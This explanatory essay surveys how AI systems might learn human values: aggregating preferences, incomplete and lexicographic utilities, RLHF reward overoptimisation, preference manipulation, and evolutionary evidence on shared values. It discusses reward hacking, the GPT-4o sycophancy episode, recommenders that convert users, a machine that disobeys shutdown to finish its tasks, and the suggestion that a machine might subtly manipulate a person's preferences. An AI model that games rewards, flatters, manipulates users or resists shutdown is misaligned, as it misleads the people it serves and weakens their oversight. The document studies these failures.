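Even correcting a false belief can lead to several different values. Armstrong imagines someone who believes that humans have souls and pigs don't, and who therefore thinks it is fine to eat pigs but wrong to defile the human body with liposuction. If she stops believing in souls, she might decide that what matters is the capacity for thought and suffering, and give up pork. She might decide that talk of defilement makes no sense, and accept liposuction. Or she might keep both of her old views and justify them by tradition instead.

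Armstrong proposes averaging over the ways her views might develop without undue influence from the machine. He says that defining these ways is vital and that he has not yet done so. The average can also be a view she would never hold. If half of the possible developments lead her to strongly oppose liposuction and the other half lead her not to mind it, the machine would act on a mild opposition that she would not feel in either case.

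Yudkowsky proposes that the machine hold back where the predictions diverge, so it would take no position on liposuction for this woman. This is safer than picking one of her possible future selves, but nobody knows how many of people's wishes would converge, because nobody can carry out the extrapolation. If few did, the machine would have little to act on. Armstrong also warns that the more weight a method gives to philosophical consistency, the greater the risk that it loses important parts of what people value.

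### Combining preferences by weight

Armstrong's main proposal is to build a utility function from all of a person's preferences, including those that conflict. He starts with what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference compares two possibilities within a person's mental model of a situation. The possibilities differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. Each preference has a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it. A machine would find many of these preferences by working out how the person would answer short hypothetical questions. It would then extend each one to new situations and add them together.

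People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to be more generous. Armstrong calls these meta-preferences, and in his procedure they can raise or lower the weights of other preferences. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, by a sympathetic critic, summarises the procedure as sorting preferences by level and combining them from the top down. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these features of mental models as the person's preferences is a normative assumption.

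*Full toy model for preference learning* describes a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs from a conveyor belt. The robot prefers a cube in the correct bin to one in the wrong bin with a weight of 20. It also prefers the correct bin to the floor, and the floor to the wrong bin, each with a weight of 12. These weights are inconsistent, because moving a cube from the wrong bin to the correct one is worth 20 in a single step but 24 if the robot puts it on the floor in between.

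The method looks for scores that match these weights as closely as possible, and gives stronger preferences more influence. If the floor scores 0, the correct bin *v* and the wrong bin −*v*, it chooses the *v* that minimises

20(2*v* − 20)² + 12(*v* − 12)² + 12(*v* − 12)²

The answer is 10.46, a compromise between the 10 implied by the first preference and the 12 implied by the other two. The robot gives eggs lower priority, so all three weights are lower by 3, and putting an egg in the correct bin scores 8.60.

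The robot also has two meta-preferences. The first, with a weight of 1, is that it should treat cubes and eggs alike. The second, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences about the bins should matter. They change the weights as follows:

| Preference | Cubes, before | Cubes, after | Eggs, before | Eggs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct bin over wrong bin | 20 | 19 | 17 | 18 |
| Correct bin over floor | 12 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
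| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Floor over conveyor belt | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier position on the belt over the next one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Resulting score for the correct bin** | **10.46** | **9.84** | **8.60** | **9.22** |

The two scores move closer together, but the wish to treat the objects alike is too weak to make the scores equal. The preferences about the conveyor belt disappear. This example shows the method at its best, because every preference affects the result in proportion to its strength and no single principle overrides the rest. Armstrong thinks real preferences usually allow some compromise. He suggests that an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online games.

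The conveyor belt also shows the method's main weakness. Before the meta-preferences take effect, the robot wants eggs not to move along the belt, but it has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor. A utility function must score both, so the method gives the two groups the same average score. An egg that has just arrived on the belt then scores +2 and one that leaves the room scores −2, whereas Armstrong says common sense would start at 0 and end at −4. The robot's preferences don't determine where the scale should start. A meta-preference happens to remove the problem here, but a person may not have one that does.

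Other gaps appear when the robot meets something new. If purple cubes arrive, it could ignore them, treat them as partly red, or put them in their own bin. Armstrong says the choice depends on how the machine generalises, on the designers' default settings, or on further meta-preferences. The same problem arises for people. One reader told Armstrong that he valued positive conscious experiences but did not know how to tell which physical systems have them, so he could not see how a machine would extend this preference to every possible world. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this.

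Armstrong hopes that most such choices will not matter much, as long as the result avoids disasters. He wants a single utility function because he expects it to stay stable if a machine modifies itself. But he recognises that people tend to reject values imposed on them, so a person might deny that she had whatever preferences the machine computed. He suggests involving her in the process, and says the machine might even subtly manipulate her preferences towards the computed ones if everyone was confident these were safe.

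### Leaving some options unranked

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion does not rank the mug against $5, and Yudkowsky's machine would hold back where its predictions diverged. A more general way to represent such gaps is to use a set of utility functions instead of one. With two functions, option *x* is at least as good as option *y* only if

*u*₁(*x*) ≥ *u*₁(*y*) and *u*₂(*x*) ≥ *u*₂(*y*)

The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a set of expected-utility functions can represent a person's preferences between lotteries, even incomplete ones, if the preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity.

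Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give an example with three options. Their options are abstract, but suppose that they are jobs, and that one function scores each job for a woman's career and the other for her family life:

| Job | Career | Family life |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.25 | 1.79 |
| B | 9.47 | 3.05 |
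| C | 9.10 | 8.88 |

Here is which comparisons survive:

| Comparison | Better for career | Better for family life | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | B | B is better |
| A and C | C | C | C is better |
| B and C | B | C | Neither is better |

A machine helping this woman could rule out job A and leave her to choose between B and C. It would not treat B and C as equally good, because raising both of C's scores by 0.1 would improve C but still leave it unranked against B, like the Fabergé egg with a dollar added to it.

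A single function would have to rank B against C. A weighted average of the two scores would put B first only if career had more than about 94% of the weight. The woman may have no particular weight in mind, and a machine that assumed one would be making the decision for her.

Benavoli and colleagues argue that forcing people to choose between options they have not ranked can mislead a machine about how rational they are. Suppose the woman must repeatedly choose between B and C, and weighs career against family slightly differently each time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that her choices will look approximately like those of someone with a single utility function who makes random errors, and makes more of them where the two scores conflict.

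This matters in their model of a machine that assists a person. The machine can carry out a plan, leave things as they are, or let the person decide. If it is certain of what she wants and believes that she makes errors, it never gains by letting her decide, so it could overrule her even when she has made no errors. If she is rational and can answer that neither option is better, and the machine uses a set of functions, then letting her decide is never worse than acting without her.

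Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, usually without letting people leave the answers unranked. Benavoli and colleagues call this approach "flawed from the start". Their criticism of the lost information is fair, but their result about overruling people depends on the machine being certain. A machine that tracked its own uncertainty might still let the woman decide, even if it had learned from forced choices.

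A machine can learn a set of utility functions from choices, at least in simulation. One program recovered the general shape of two hidden functions from 100 choices in which the simulated person could select more than one option. But that person followed exactly the rule that the program assumed, and a real person would also make mistakes. Someone has to decide how many functions to look for and how to tell a mistake from a gap in the person's preferences.

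The main objection to leaving gaps is that a machine may have too little guidance. The more functions in the set, the less often they all agree. If each one ranked two options at random, two functions would agree half the time, five about 6% of the time, and ten only 0.2% of the time. Real concerns are often correlated, so agreement should be more common, but a machine that must act will still meet cases where the functions disagree. It can then ask the person, keep to the status quo or choose arbitrarily. Asking works for a choice of job but is less practical when a machine makes thousands of small decisions an hour.

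### When no amount of one good outweighs another

Benavoli and colleagues also want machines to give some goods absolute priority over others. Ordinary utility functions can't do this because they are Archimedean, meaning that enough of a lesser good always outweighs a greater one. Non-Archimedean utilities allow a good to take priority over any amount of a lesser one.

Their example is a machine that should shut down when someone tells it to. Suppose the designers give it 10 points for each task it finishes and 25 points for obeying an instruction to shut down. If it has three tasks left when the instruction comes, it gets 30 points for ignoring the instruction and 25 for obeying. The designers could raise the reward for obeying to 1,000, but 101 tasks would still be worth more. If they made the reward infinite, the machine could no longer compare tasks, because infinity plus 10 is the same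 as infinity plus 5.

The proposed solution is a lexicographic utility, which ranks options much as a dictionary orders words. The machine gives each plan two scores, one for obedience and one for the task. It compares task scores only if the obedience scores are equal:

- (1, 0) beats (0, 1,000), so the machine shuts down when told to, however many tasks are left.
- (1, 10) beats (1, 5), so it chooses the more useful of two plans that both obey.

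An obedient machine stops when told to stop and otherwise continues, so it has no reason to cause or prevent its own shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues recommend building this priority on obedience into the machine, because it would be difficult to learn from examples of people's choices.

The word "requires" in their title is too strong, because a large finite reward would also work if the designers knew the most the machine could ever gain by disobeying. The argument for absolute priority is that they may not know this. But absolute priority works badly under uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues point out that driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a machine that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive out for coffee. They think shutdown is a better candidate for absolute priority because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences.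 Even so, if the machine could always do a little more to make sure it would receive a shutdown instruction, it might do that forever and never start its tasks.

Absolute priority is even less convincing as a description of what people want. Many parents would say that no amount of money could make up for the death of a child, but they drive their children to the cinema despite the small risk of a fatal crash. Their choices suggest that they weigh small risks to life against ordinary pleasures.

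### Preferences that people construct when they choose

All four approaches assume that a person has at least some preferences before anyone asks about them. Paul Slovic, who discovered with Lichtenstein that gamblers rank bets one way when pricing them and another way when choosing between them, came to doubt this and argued that people often construct their preferences while answering a question. On this view, neither a gambler's price nor his choice is a distorted report of a ranking he already had.

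*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence for this view and applies it to AI. After choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Measuring a preference can therefore change it. Tools also affect what people want by making some actions easier to notice and carry out than others.

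If Slovic is right about a particular choice, an economist has no underlying preference to purify. Extrapolation could start only from the person's answer to an earlier question, and different questions could lead to different results. Armstrong's approach is less vulnerable to this problem because he describes his utility function as something the machine constructs rather than discovers. Using a set of utility functions could leave the matter open until the person had formed a view.

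The view fits some preferences better than others. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. They cite research suggesting that people across cultures organise their values around a few shared concerns, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and that these concerns are relatively persistent. Someone who constructs a preference between two gambles on the spot may have wanted for decades to keep her children safe. But her concern for security doesn't determine which pension she should buy, so she may still have to construct many of the preferences that a machine would need to know.

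Kanwal and Tran conclude that AI systems should not aim only to satisfy the preferences people have now. These systems will influence those preferences anyway, so designers should regulate that influence over time. They describe this as a control problem in which a system's actions change both the world and what the person wants from it. Under a good system, the person's values would develop coherently, based on accurate beliefs and without manipulation, and she would endorse the changes on reflection.

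Some deliberate influence on preferences is widely accepted. Schools try to teach fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. But a person's approval of a change in their preferences is a weak safeguard when a system can influence that person. If a companion app gradually persuades a lonely man that he doesn't need friends, he may sincerely approve of the change afterwards, even though it would have horrified him a year earlier. Designers would have to decide whether his earlier or later judgement should count.

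## What goes wrong when human preferences are used as an objective?

A model of someone's preferences can predict her choices well and still be a bad thing to maximise. Suppose a model scores 1,000 possible answers to a question. It ranks 999 of them as she would, but gives the highest score to the remaining one, which is terrible. If a researcher tests the model on random pairs of answers, the terrible one will appear in only 0.2% of the pairs, so the model will predict her choice at least 99.8% of the time. But a machine that searches all 1,000 answers for the highest score will pick the terrible one every time.

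The test mostly covers ordinary answers, but the search finds the answer the model overrates most. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising for it.

### Objectives that leave something out

An objective can also fail by omitting something people care about, even if it is accurate about everything it includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can change the world only through a robot. She always prefers more of each of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited and each attribute has a minimum. The robot's objective includes only some of these attributes, and the robot increases it as far as resources allow.

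In an example with two goods, a machine manages a woman's budget of 100. It spends *x* on her home and saves the rest, *y*, which is negative if the machine borrows. Her utility is 10√*x* + *y*, so each extra unit spent on the home adds less to her utility than the one before. The designers forgot about savings and told the machine to maximise *x*.

| Spent on home (the machine's objective) | Savings | Her utility |
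|---|---|---|
| 4 (starting point) | 96 | 116 |
| 25 | 75 | 125 |
| 64 | 36 | 116 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 400 | −300 | −100 |
| 900 | −800 | −500 |

The machine helps her until it has spent 25, and by the time it has spent 64 it has undone all the good it did. If it cannot borrow, it stops at 100 and leaves her moderately worse off than when she started. If it can borrow 800, her utility falls to −500.

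Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum. Under two conditions, the robot will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, whatever algorithm it uses. First, some missing attribute must have a low enough minimum, such as a large debt. Second, pushing any attribute far enough up or down must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, which usually happens when each attribute brings diminishing returns. The second condition would fail if the woman's utility were 2*x* + *y*, because each unit moved from savings to her home would make her better off by 1. The robot could then borrow forever without harming her.

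The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the machine can keep helping if the person regularly updates its objective to include the attributes that currently matter most to her relative to their cost. In the example, she would stop the machine when it had spent 25. This works only if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for her to react, and does not interfere when she changes its objective. She also has to notice that her savings are falling.

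Another solution is to have the machine leave everything outside its objective as it was. That would protect the woman's savings, but the machine could then do nothing for her home, because every extra unit it spent there would have to come from them. People would also find it hard to tell the machine to leave alone things they haven't thought of.

### How preference comparisons train AI systems

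Developers of language models seldom write objectives by hand. Many use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that fits these choices, usually on the assumption that people are noisily rational. The developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that it maximises

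average score − penalty × distance from the original model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. The penalty is necessary because, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, training changes the kind of answers that the language model produces, so the reward model may have to score answers unlike any that people compared.

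The method assumes that each rater has a stable reward function and that the rater's choices reveal it, apart from random error. This assumption fails for raters who leave some answers unranked or construct a preference on the spot. The method also assumes that the way developers ask for preferences makes no difference. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which raters who believed they were training a machine sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

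### How much optimisation is too much

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of optimising too hard for a reward model. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised for the smaller models' scores. The gold score rose at first, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and later fell.

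One simple way to optimise is to generate *N* answers and keep the one with the highest score. Researchers usually assign this a KL divergence of

*K* = ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*

Keeping the best of 19 answers gives a *K* of about 2, and keeping the best of 8,192 gives about 8. *APLOT* (2025) reports that the gold scores of several reward models levelled off or fell once *K* passed 2. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared the answers selected by three reward models. The standard type gave its selections the highest scores, but the gold model rated those selections lowest. Both papers introduce new reward models that did better in these tests, so the researchers had an interest in showing the weaknesses of the older ones. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes that over-optimisation persists across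 methods, including direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

More comparisons help, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for how much improvement is possible with *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of *K*:

improvement ∝ √(the smaller of ln *M* and *K*)

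Further optimisation can still help while *K* is below roughly ln *M*, but beyond that point the data no longer supports it. Taken at face value, this rule implies that doubling the improvement possible with 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion, comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the rule about data by training reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured the best gold score each could achieve on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest reward model, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in these scores and a version without the square root explained 99.0%, so these scores barely distinguished the two. Results for two larger reward models favoured the square root when the comparisons contained no errors.

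In all these experiments the gold scores came from another AI model, and Aouad and colleagues leave testing their rule on human preferences to future work. If the gold model shared a flaw with the smaller models, such as overrating long answers, optimisation could exploit it without lowering the gold score, so the experiments could miss some of the harm. They do show that a reward model's score can keep rising while a more capable model's assessment of the same answers gets worse.

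### Flattery that people really liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Users who tried the update before its full release seemed to like it, though some of OpenAI's testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. The update combined several changes, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

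Human ratings can be a bad objective even when a reward model predicts them accurately. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to flattery may like it at that moment, even if on reflection she would rather have honest advice. A more accurate model of her ratings would then reward flattery more reliably. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) points out that in standard RLHF people judge an answer after reading it. A language model can therefore score well by persuading them that the answer is good, for instance by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out information.

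### Preferences that the machine can change

Carroll and colleagues extend this to systems that change what people want. In their example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and would score the first one at −100. But seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he would score each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him three in a row scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximised the total of Bob's scores, each based on his preferences at the time, would therefore convert him if it looked at least three steps ahead.

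They compare eight standards for deciding which of a person's preferences should count, and find a weakness in each. Here are five of them:

| Preferences that count | What the system does with Bob | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Those he has at the end | Converts him, even if it can act only once | Ignores any earlier objection |
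| Those he has at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one |
| Those he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences further |
| All those he could have, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing except inaction |

A system that serves a person's initial preferences can even change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would encourage him to become a poet and to remain one, even if it made him miserable.

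Of the other three standards, one forbids the system from changing how preferences develop, one has it consider only the immediate reward, and one treats a single set of preferences as authoritative, as coherent extrapolated volition does. Considering only the immediate reward would protect Bob, because the first conspiracy theory scores −100. But it would also encourage clickbait, which attracts people now but later makes them trust the recommendations less. A system that planned further ahead would take that loss of trust into account.

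These small invented problems show why the numbers alone cannot settle which standard is right, though not how often real systems change people's preferences. Suppose Bob is a reluctant piano pupil who dislikes his first lesson and then comes to love playing. The scores could be the same, but many people would want his teacher to persist. Someone has to judge which changes in preference are legitimate, and that judgment is another normative assumption.

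People can express different preferences even when what they want stays the same. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The participants then compared short clips of the vehicle's path. In one clip, the vehicle might make three moves away from its destination and collect a coin, scoring −2. In another, it might make three moves towards its destination and collect nothing, scoring −3. The vehicle scores more points in the first clip but makes better decisions in the second, because it gets closer to its destination.

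Showing participants either the points earned in each clip or a measure of decision quality made them choose more in line with whichever they were shown. Training people to use either criterion had a similar effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" also moved choices slightly towards points.

One intervention, asking which path reflected better decision-making, had no statistically significant effect, and participants who had learned to judge decisions did not reliably carry this over to a different game. Most groups had only nine or ten people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see such interventions as a way to improve training, because a program can learn more accurate rewards if people choose in the way it assumes. The learned rewards were more accurate in most of their experiments. But the results also imply that developers who have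 not thought about a question's wording may unknowingly influence the answers.

### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that AI researchers rely too heavily on preferences in general. They describe a "preferentist" approach made up of four theses and propose an alternative to each:

| Preferentist thesis | Main objections | Proposed alternative |
|---|---|---|
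| People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function | People make systematic errors, and their preferences come from reasons and values that the function leaves out | Model people's limited reasoning and the concepts they use to evaluate options |
| Rational agents maximise expected utility, so AI systems should too | Rationality does not require this, and the theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable | Build tools with preferences that are coherent only locally, or systems that reason about which preferences to have |
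| An AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences | Preferences change over time and conflict between contexts | Follow the standards of a good assistant |
| An AI system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences | The combination may not reflect people's welfare, and people may gain by misreporting what they want | Follow norms that the people affected have negotiated for the system's role |

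The objection to the third thesis fits the examples of Bob and GPT-4o well. A good assistant does not flatter a client into a bad decision, even if the client would enjoy the flattery. But the standard of a good assistant does not settle some hard cases. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Good human assistants could disagree about what to do, so designers would still have to choose between her earlier and later wishes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their arguments as a research agenda and do not claim a decisive case for any one thesis.

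Using human preferences as an objective appears to be common in AI alignment research. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 91% did not specify whose values they meant, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation.

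Some of these figures are less surprising given how Smart and colleagues chose their sample. They started from four influential papers, including the ones that established RLHF for language models, and chose from papers published up to 2024 that cited them. Research that builds on RLHF is likely to use preferences. The reviewers also agreed on only 53% of papers when judging whether a paper's account of values was "thin" or "thick", compared with about 85% when judging whether values meant preferences or principles.

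The distinction between thin and thick concepts comes from philosophy and anthropology. "Good" is thin because it evaluates something without describing it much, whereas "courageous" is thick because it both evaluates and describes. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems use thick models of value, which would record why people care about things and how their values relate to one another. Two people may both put their careers before their relationships, one out of ambition and the other because of social pressure. Their preferences look identical, but a thick model would record their different reasons. Similarly, if someone asked for help with her health, an assistant might find out that she meant energy and joy in daily life, not the longest possible lifespan.

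Edelman and colleagues want these models to separate values from addictions and passing fads, represent values that communities share, and apply to new situations. They argue that written principles, which some developers already give language models, are not enough because they lack structure. For instance, an AI moderator following a vague rule against slurs might ban members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed.

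The proposal would help a machine identify what the woman with the budget wants money for, but Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Designers would also need to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues suggest including what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility. They openly state that this is a normative assumption, and people could still disagree about which of their own wants it excludes.

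### Can a better utility function solve the problem?

A defender of utility functions can reply that most of these failures come from bad functions. Mathematically, a utility function can assign numbers to whole histories, not just to money, pleasure or final outcomes. Those histories can include whether a machine kept its promises, respected a person's rights or changed her preferences without her consent. Carroll and colleagues themselves express all their standards as functions of this kind, with a person's changing preferences included in the history.

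This answers Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection that a reward function cannot express preferences about things that extend over time. A function of the whole history can distinguish keeping a promise from doing the same thing by chance, which a reward that depends only on the present situation cannot do. It answers their other objections less well. If a function can include anything, telling designers that a machine should maximise one gives them almost no guidance about what to include. They still have to find out which histories people would accept, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies if they leave out something important.

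Defenders can add that the machine should be uncertain about its objective. Suppose that the machine managing the woman's budget thinks there is a probability *p* that she cares about savings as well as her home. It would then maximise

10√*x* + *p* × *y*

If *p* is 50%, the machine spends 100 and borrows nothing. That is still more than the 25 that would be best for her, but her utility is 100 and the machine no longer borrows as much as it can. It also has a reason to ask her about savings before spending anything, because her answer could change its plan.

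Uncertainty protects her less if the machine has little doubt. If *p* is 10%, the machine spends 2,500 and borrows 2,400, leaving her with a utility of −1,900. If neither the designers nor the machine considered savings, *p* is zero. The machine could then be very uncertain about how much she likes new curtains and still borrow without limit to pay for them.

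## What would values learned from human nature include, and what would they leave out?

The machine that managed a woman's budget harmed her because its designers had left out her savings. A machine that inferred human values from biology could do similar harm if biology explained only some of what people care about. Two proposals give the most detail about what such a machine would start with.

### Emotional systems and evolved preferences

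Sarma and Hay divide human values into three parts: mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, they rely on Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems that all mammals share and that lie mostly below the cortex.

| System | What it leads a mammal to do | How it feels |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking | Explore, and look for food or shelter | Good or bad, depending on the circumstances |
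| Rage | Attack a particular threat | Usually bad, but victory can bring triumph or glory |
| Fear | Freeze, then perhaps flee or fight | Bad |
| Lust | Court and mate | Can be bad if the desire goes unsatisfied |
| Care | Look after offspring and other loved ones | Often very good |
| Panic and grief | Seek company after a separation | Deep psychological pain |
| Play | Play-fight and make friends | Good |

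A machine would refine this starting point by observing people, and perhaps by learning from literature and films. It would combine mammalian values with its own kind of cognition instead of ours. Sarma and Hay think it might arrive at some cultural values by itself and find others unnecessary, such as norms that people developed because food was scarce. They stress that mammalian values are not the same as human values. Rats have the same seven systems, so nearly every difference between what people and rats want has to come from the other two parts.

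Dearnaley, an independent AI alignment researcher and former AI engineer, gives evolution a larger role. His December 2025 post *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* includes every evolved preference about outcomes, from liking flowers, seashores and temperatures around 75°F to liking honesty. Some of these preferences serve a person and her relatives, such as wanting all the money in every bank vault in town. Others are compromises that let people live together, such as accepting that most of that money belongs to someone else.

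Dearnaley does not think these adaptations amount to a utility function, because they rank outcomes only approximately and leave many pairs unranked. He thinks people have clear moral intuitions against killing everyone, against incest and in favour of fairness. Their intuitions are unclear on many other subjects, and give little or no guidance on quantum mechanics or the moons of Jupiter.

Many utility functions fit a ranking with so many gaps. Suppose there are ten possible futures, and human nature determines only that the one in which everyone dies is the worst. The other nine can come in any order, which leaves 362,880 possible rankings. A machine whose goal was to turn everyone into paperclips would fit none of these rankings, but the definition wouldn't help a better machine choose among them.

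When a reader objected that human values conflict, Dearnaley replied that his definition covers only the values that the great majority of people share. The amount of guidance it gives therefore depends on how much their values overlap.

### How much do people share?

Since heritability cannot answer this, researchers have compared societies and studied infants.

In a 2019 study, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where someone who stole openly could win admiration for showing that he was not afraid of anyone.

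This is strong evidence that societies rarely condemn these kinds of cooperation. But ethnographers did not record all seven in every society. The researchers also chose the seven in advance from a theory that morality consists of ways to cooperate, so they could not have discovered shared values of other kinds. Agreement at this level also doesn't settle most decisions. Two societies may both praise helping relatives but disagree about whether an official should give his nephew a job.

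Economic games reveal some of this disagreement. Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with an anonymous partner. If the partner rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A partner who cared only about money would accept any offer, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. People did not generally play this way in any of the 15 societies.

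Their offers differed widely, however. The Machiguenga of Peru offered 26% on average and rarely rejected low offers, while the Lamalera whale hunters of Indonesia offered 58%. Some Au and Gnau players in Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates a heavy obligation. In the results published in 2001, how much people traded in markets and how much they gained from working with people outside their families accounted for 68% of the variation in average offers, though that figure is rough because the study covered only 15 societies. A machine could learn from these games that people everywhere care about more than their own share of the money, but it could not learn what counts as a fair offer.

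Dearnaley gives incest as one example of a clear intuition. The Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed in 1891 that people who grow up together become sexually averse to one another, which would protect them from the genetic risks of inbreeding. Researchers have tested his proposal on unrelated children who grew up in Israeli kibbutzim, in communal groups of about the same age. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages among people raised in kibbutzim and found only 14 between members of the same group. None of those couples had been together throughout their first six years.

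People often marry someone of a different age, so few of these children might have married within their group anyway. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people who had grown up this way and found little evidence of aversion. Evidence from Taiwan avoids part of this problem, because some families there adopted infant girls and raised them to marry their sons. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who met as adults.

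Even if Westermarck was right, the adaptation does not match the moral rule against incest. It would make a man averse to an unrelated girl he grew up with, but not to a sister he first met as an adult. Most people who condemn incest would object only to the relationship with the sister. A man's aversion to his own sister also does not explain why he objects when two siblings he doesn't know sleep together. A machine that learned only the adaptation would not learn that the rule depends on kinship or that it applies to other people's relationships.

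### Do infants prefer helpers?

Experiments with infants could show whether people favour kindness before they have had much chance to learn it. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, describes the best-known one, which she published with Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom in 2007. Infants watched a puppet try and fail to climb a hill. One character pushed it up the hill, and another pushed it down. Given a choice between the two characters, nearly all the infants reached for the helper.

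Critics suggested that the infants simply liked the character they associated with the climber's bouncing. Hamlin ran further experiments that separated the effect of bouncing from that of social cues, and found that the infants' choices depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal. This supported her interpretation, but other researchers had trouble repeating the basic finding. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice failed to reproduce a related result, in which the puppet was trying to open a box. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin, and half of their infants chose the helper.

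The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant experiments in many laboratories at once. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, including Hamlin, published the results in 2025. They tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents and got usable data from 567.

| Experiment | Age | Chose the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Hill, 2007 | 6 months | 12 of 12 |
| Hill, 2007 | 10 months | 14 of 16 |
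| Box, 2011 | 9 months | 75% |
| Hill, Schlingloff and colleagues | 14–16 months | 16 of 32 |
| Hill, ManyBabies | 5.5–10.5 months | 49% |

The ManyBabies researchers also showed some infants an object with no face or goals that one character pushed up the hill and another pushed down. Of these infants, 56% preferred the character that pushed it up. Neither percentage differed reliably from chance.

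Some evidence still suggests that infants prefer helpers. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports that 11-month-olds looked more at a helper in a scenario involving a ball. It suggests that this scenario may produce a larger effect than the hill scenario, and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026), a review of the consortium's first decade, concludes that only some findings about infants replicate well, and that larger samples alone will not solve the problems with current methods.

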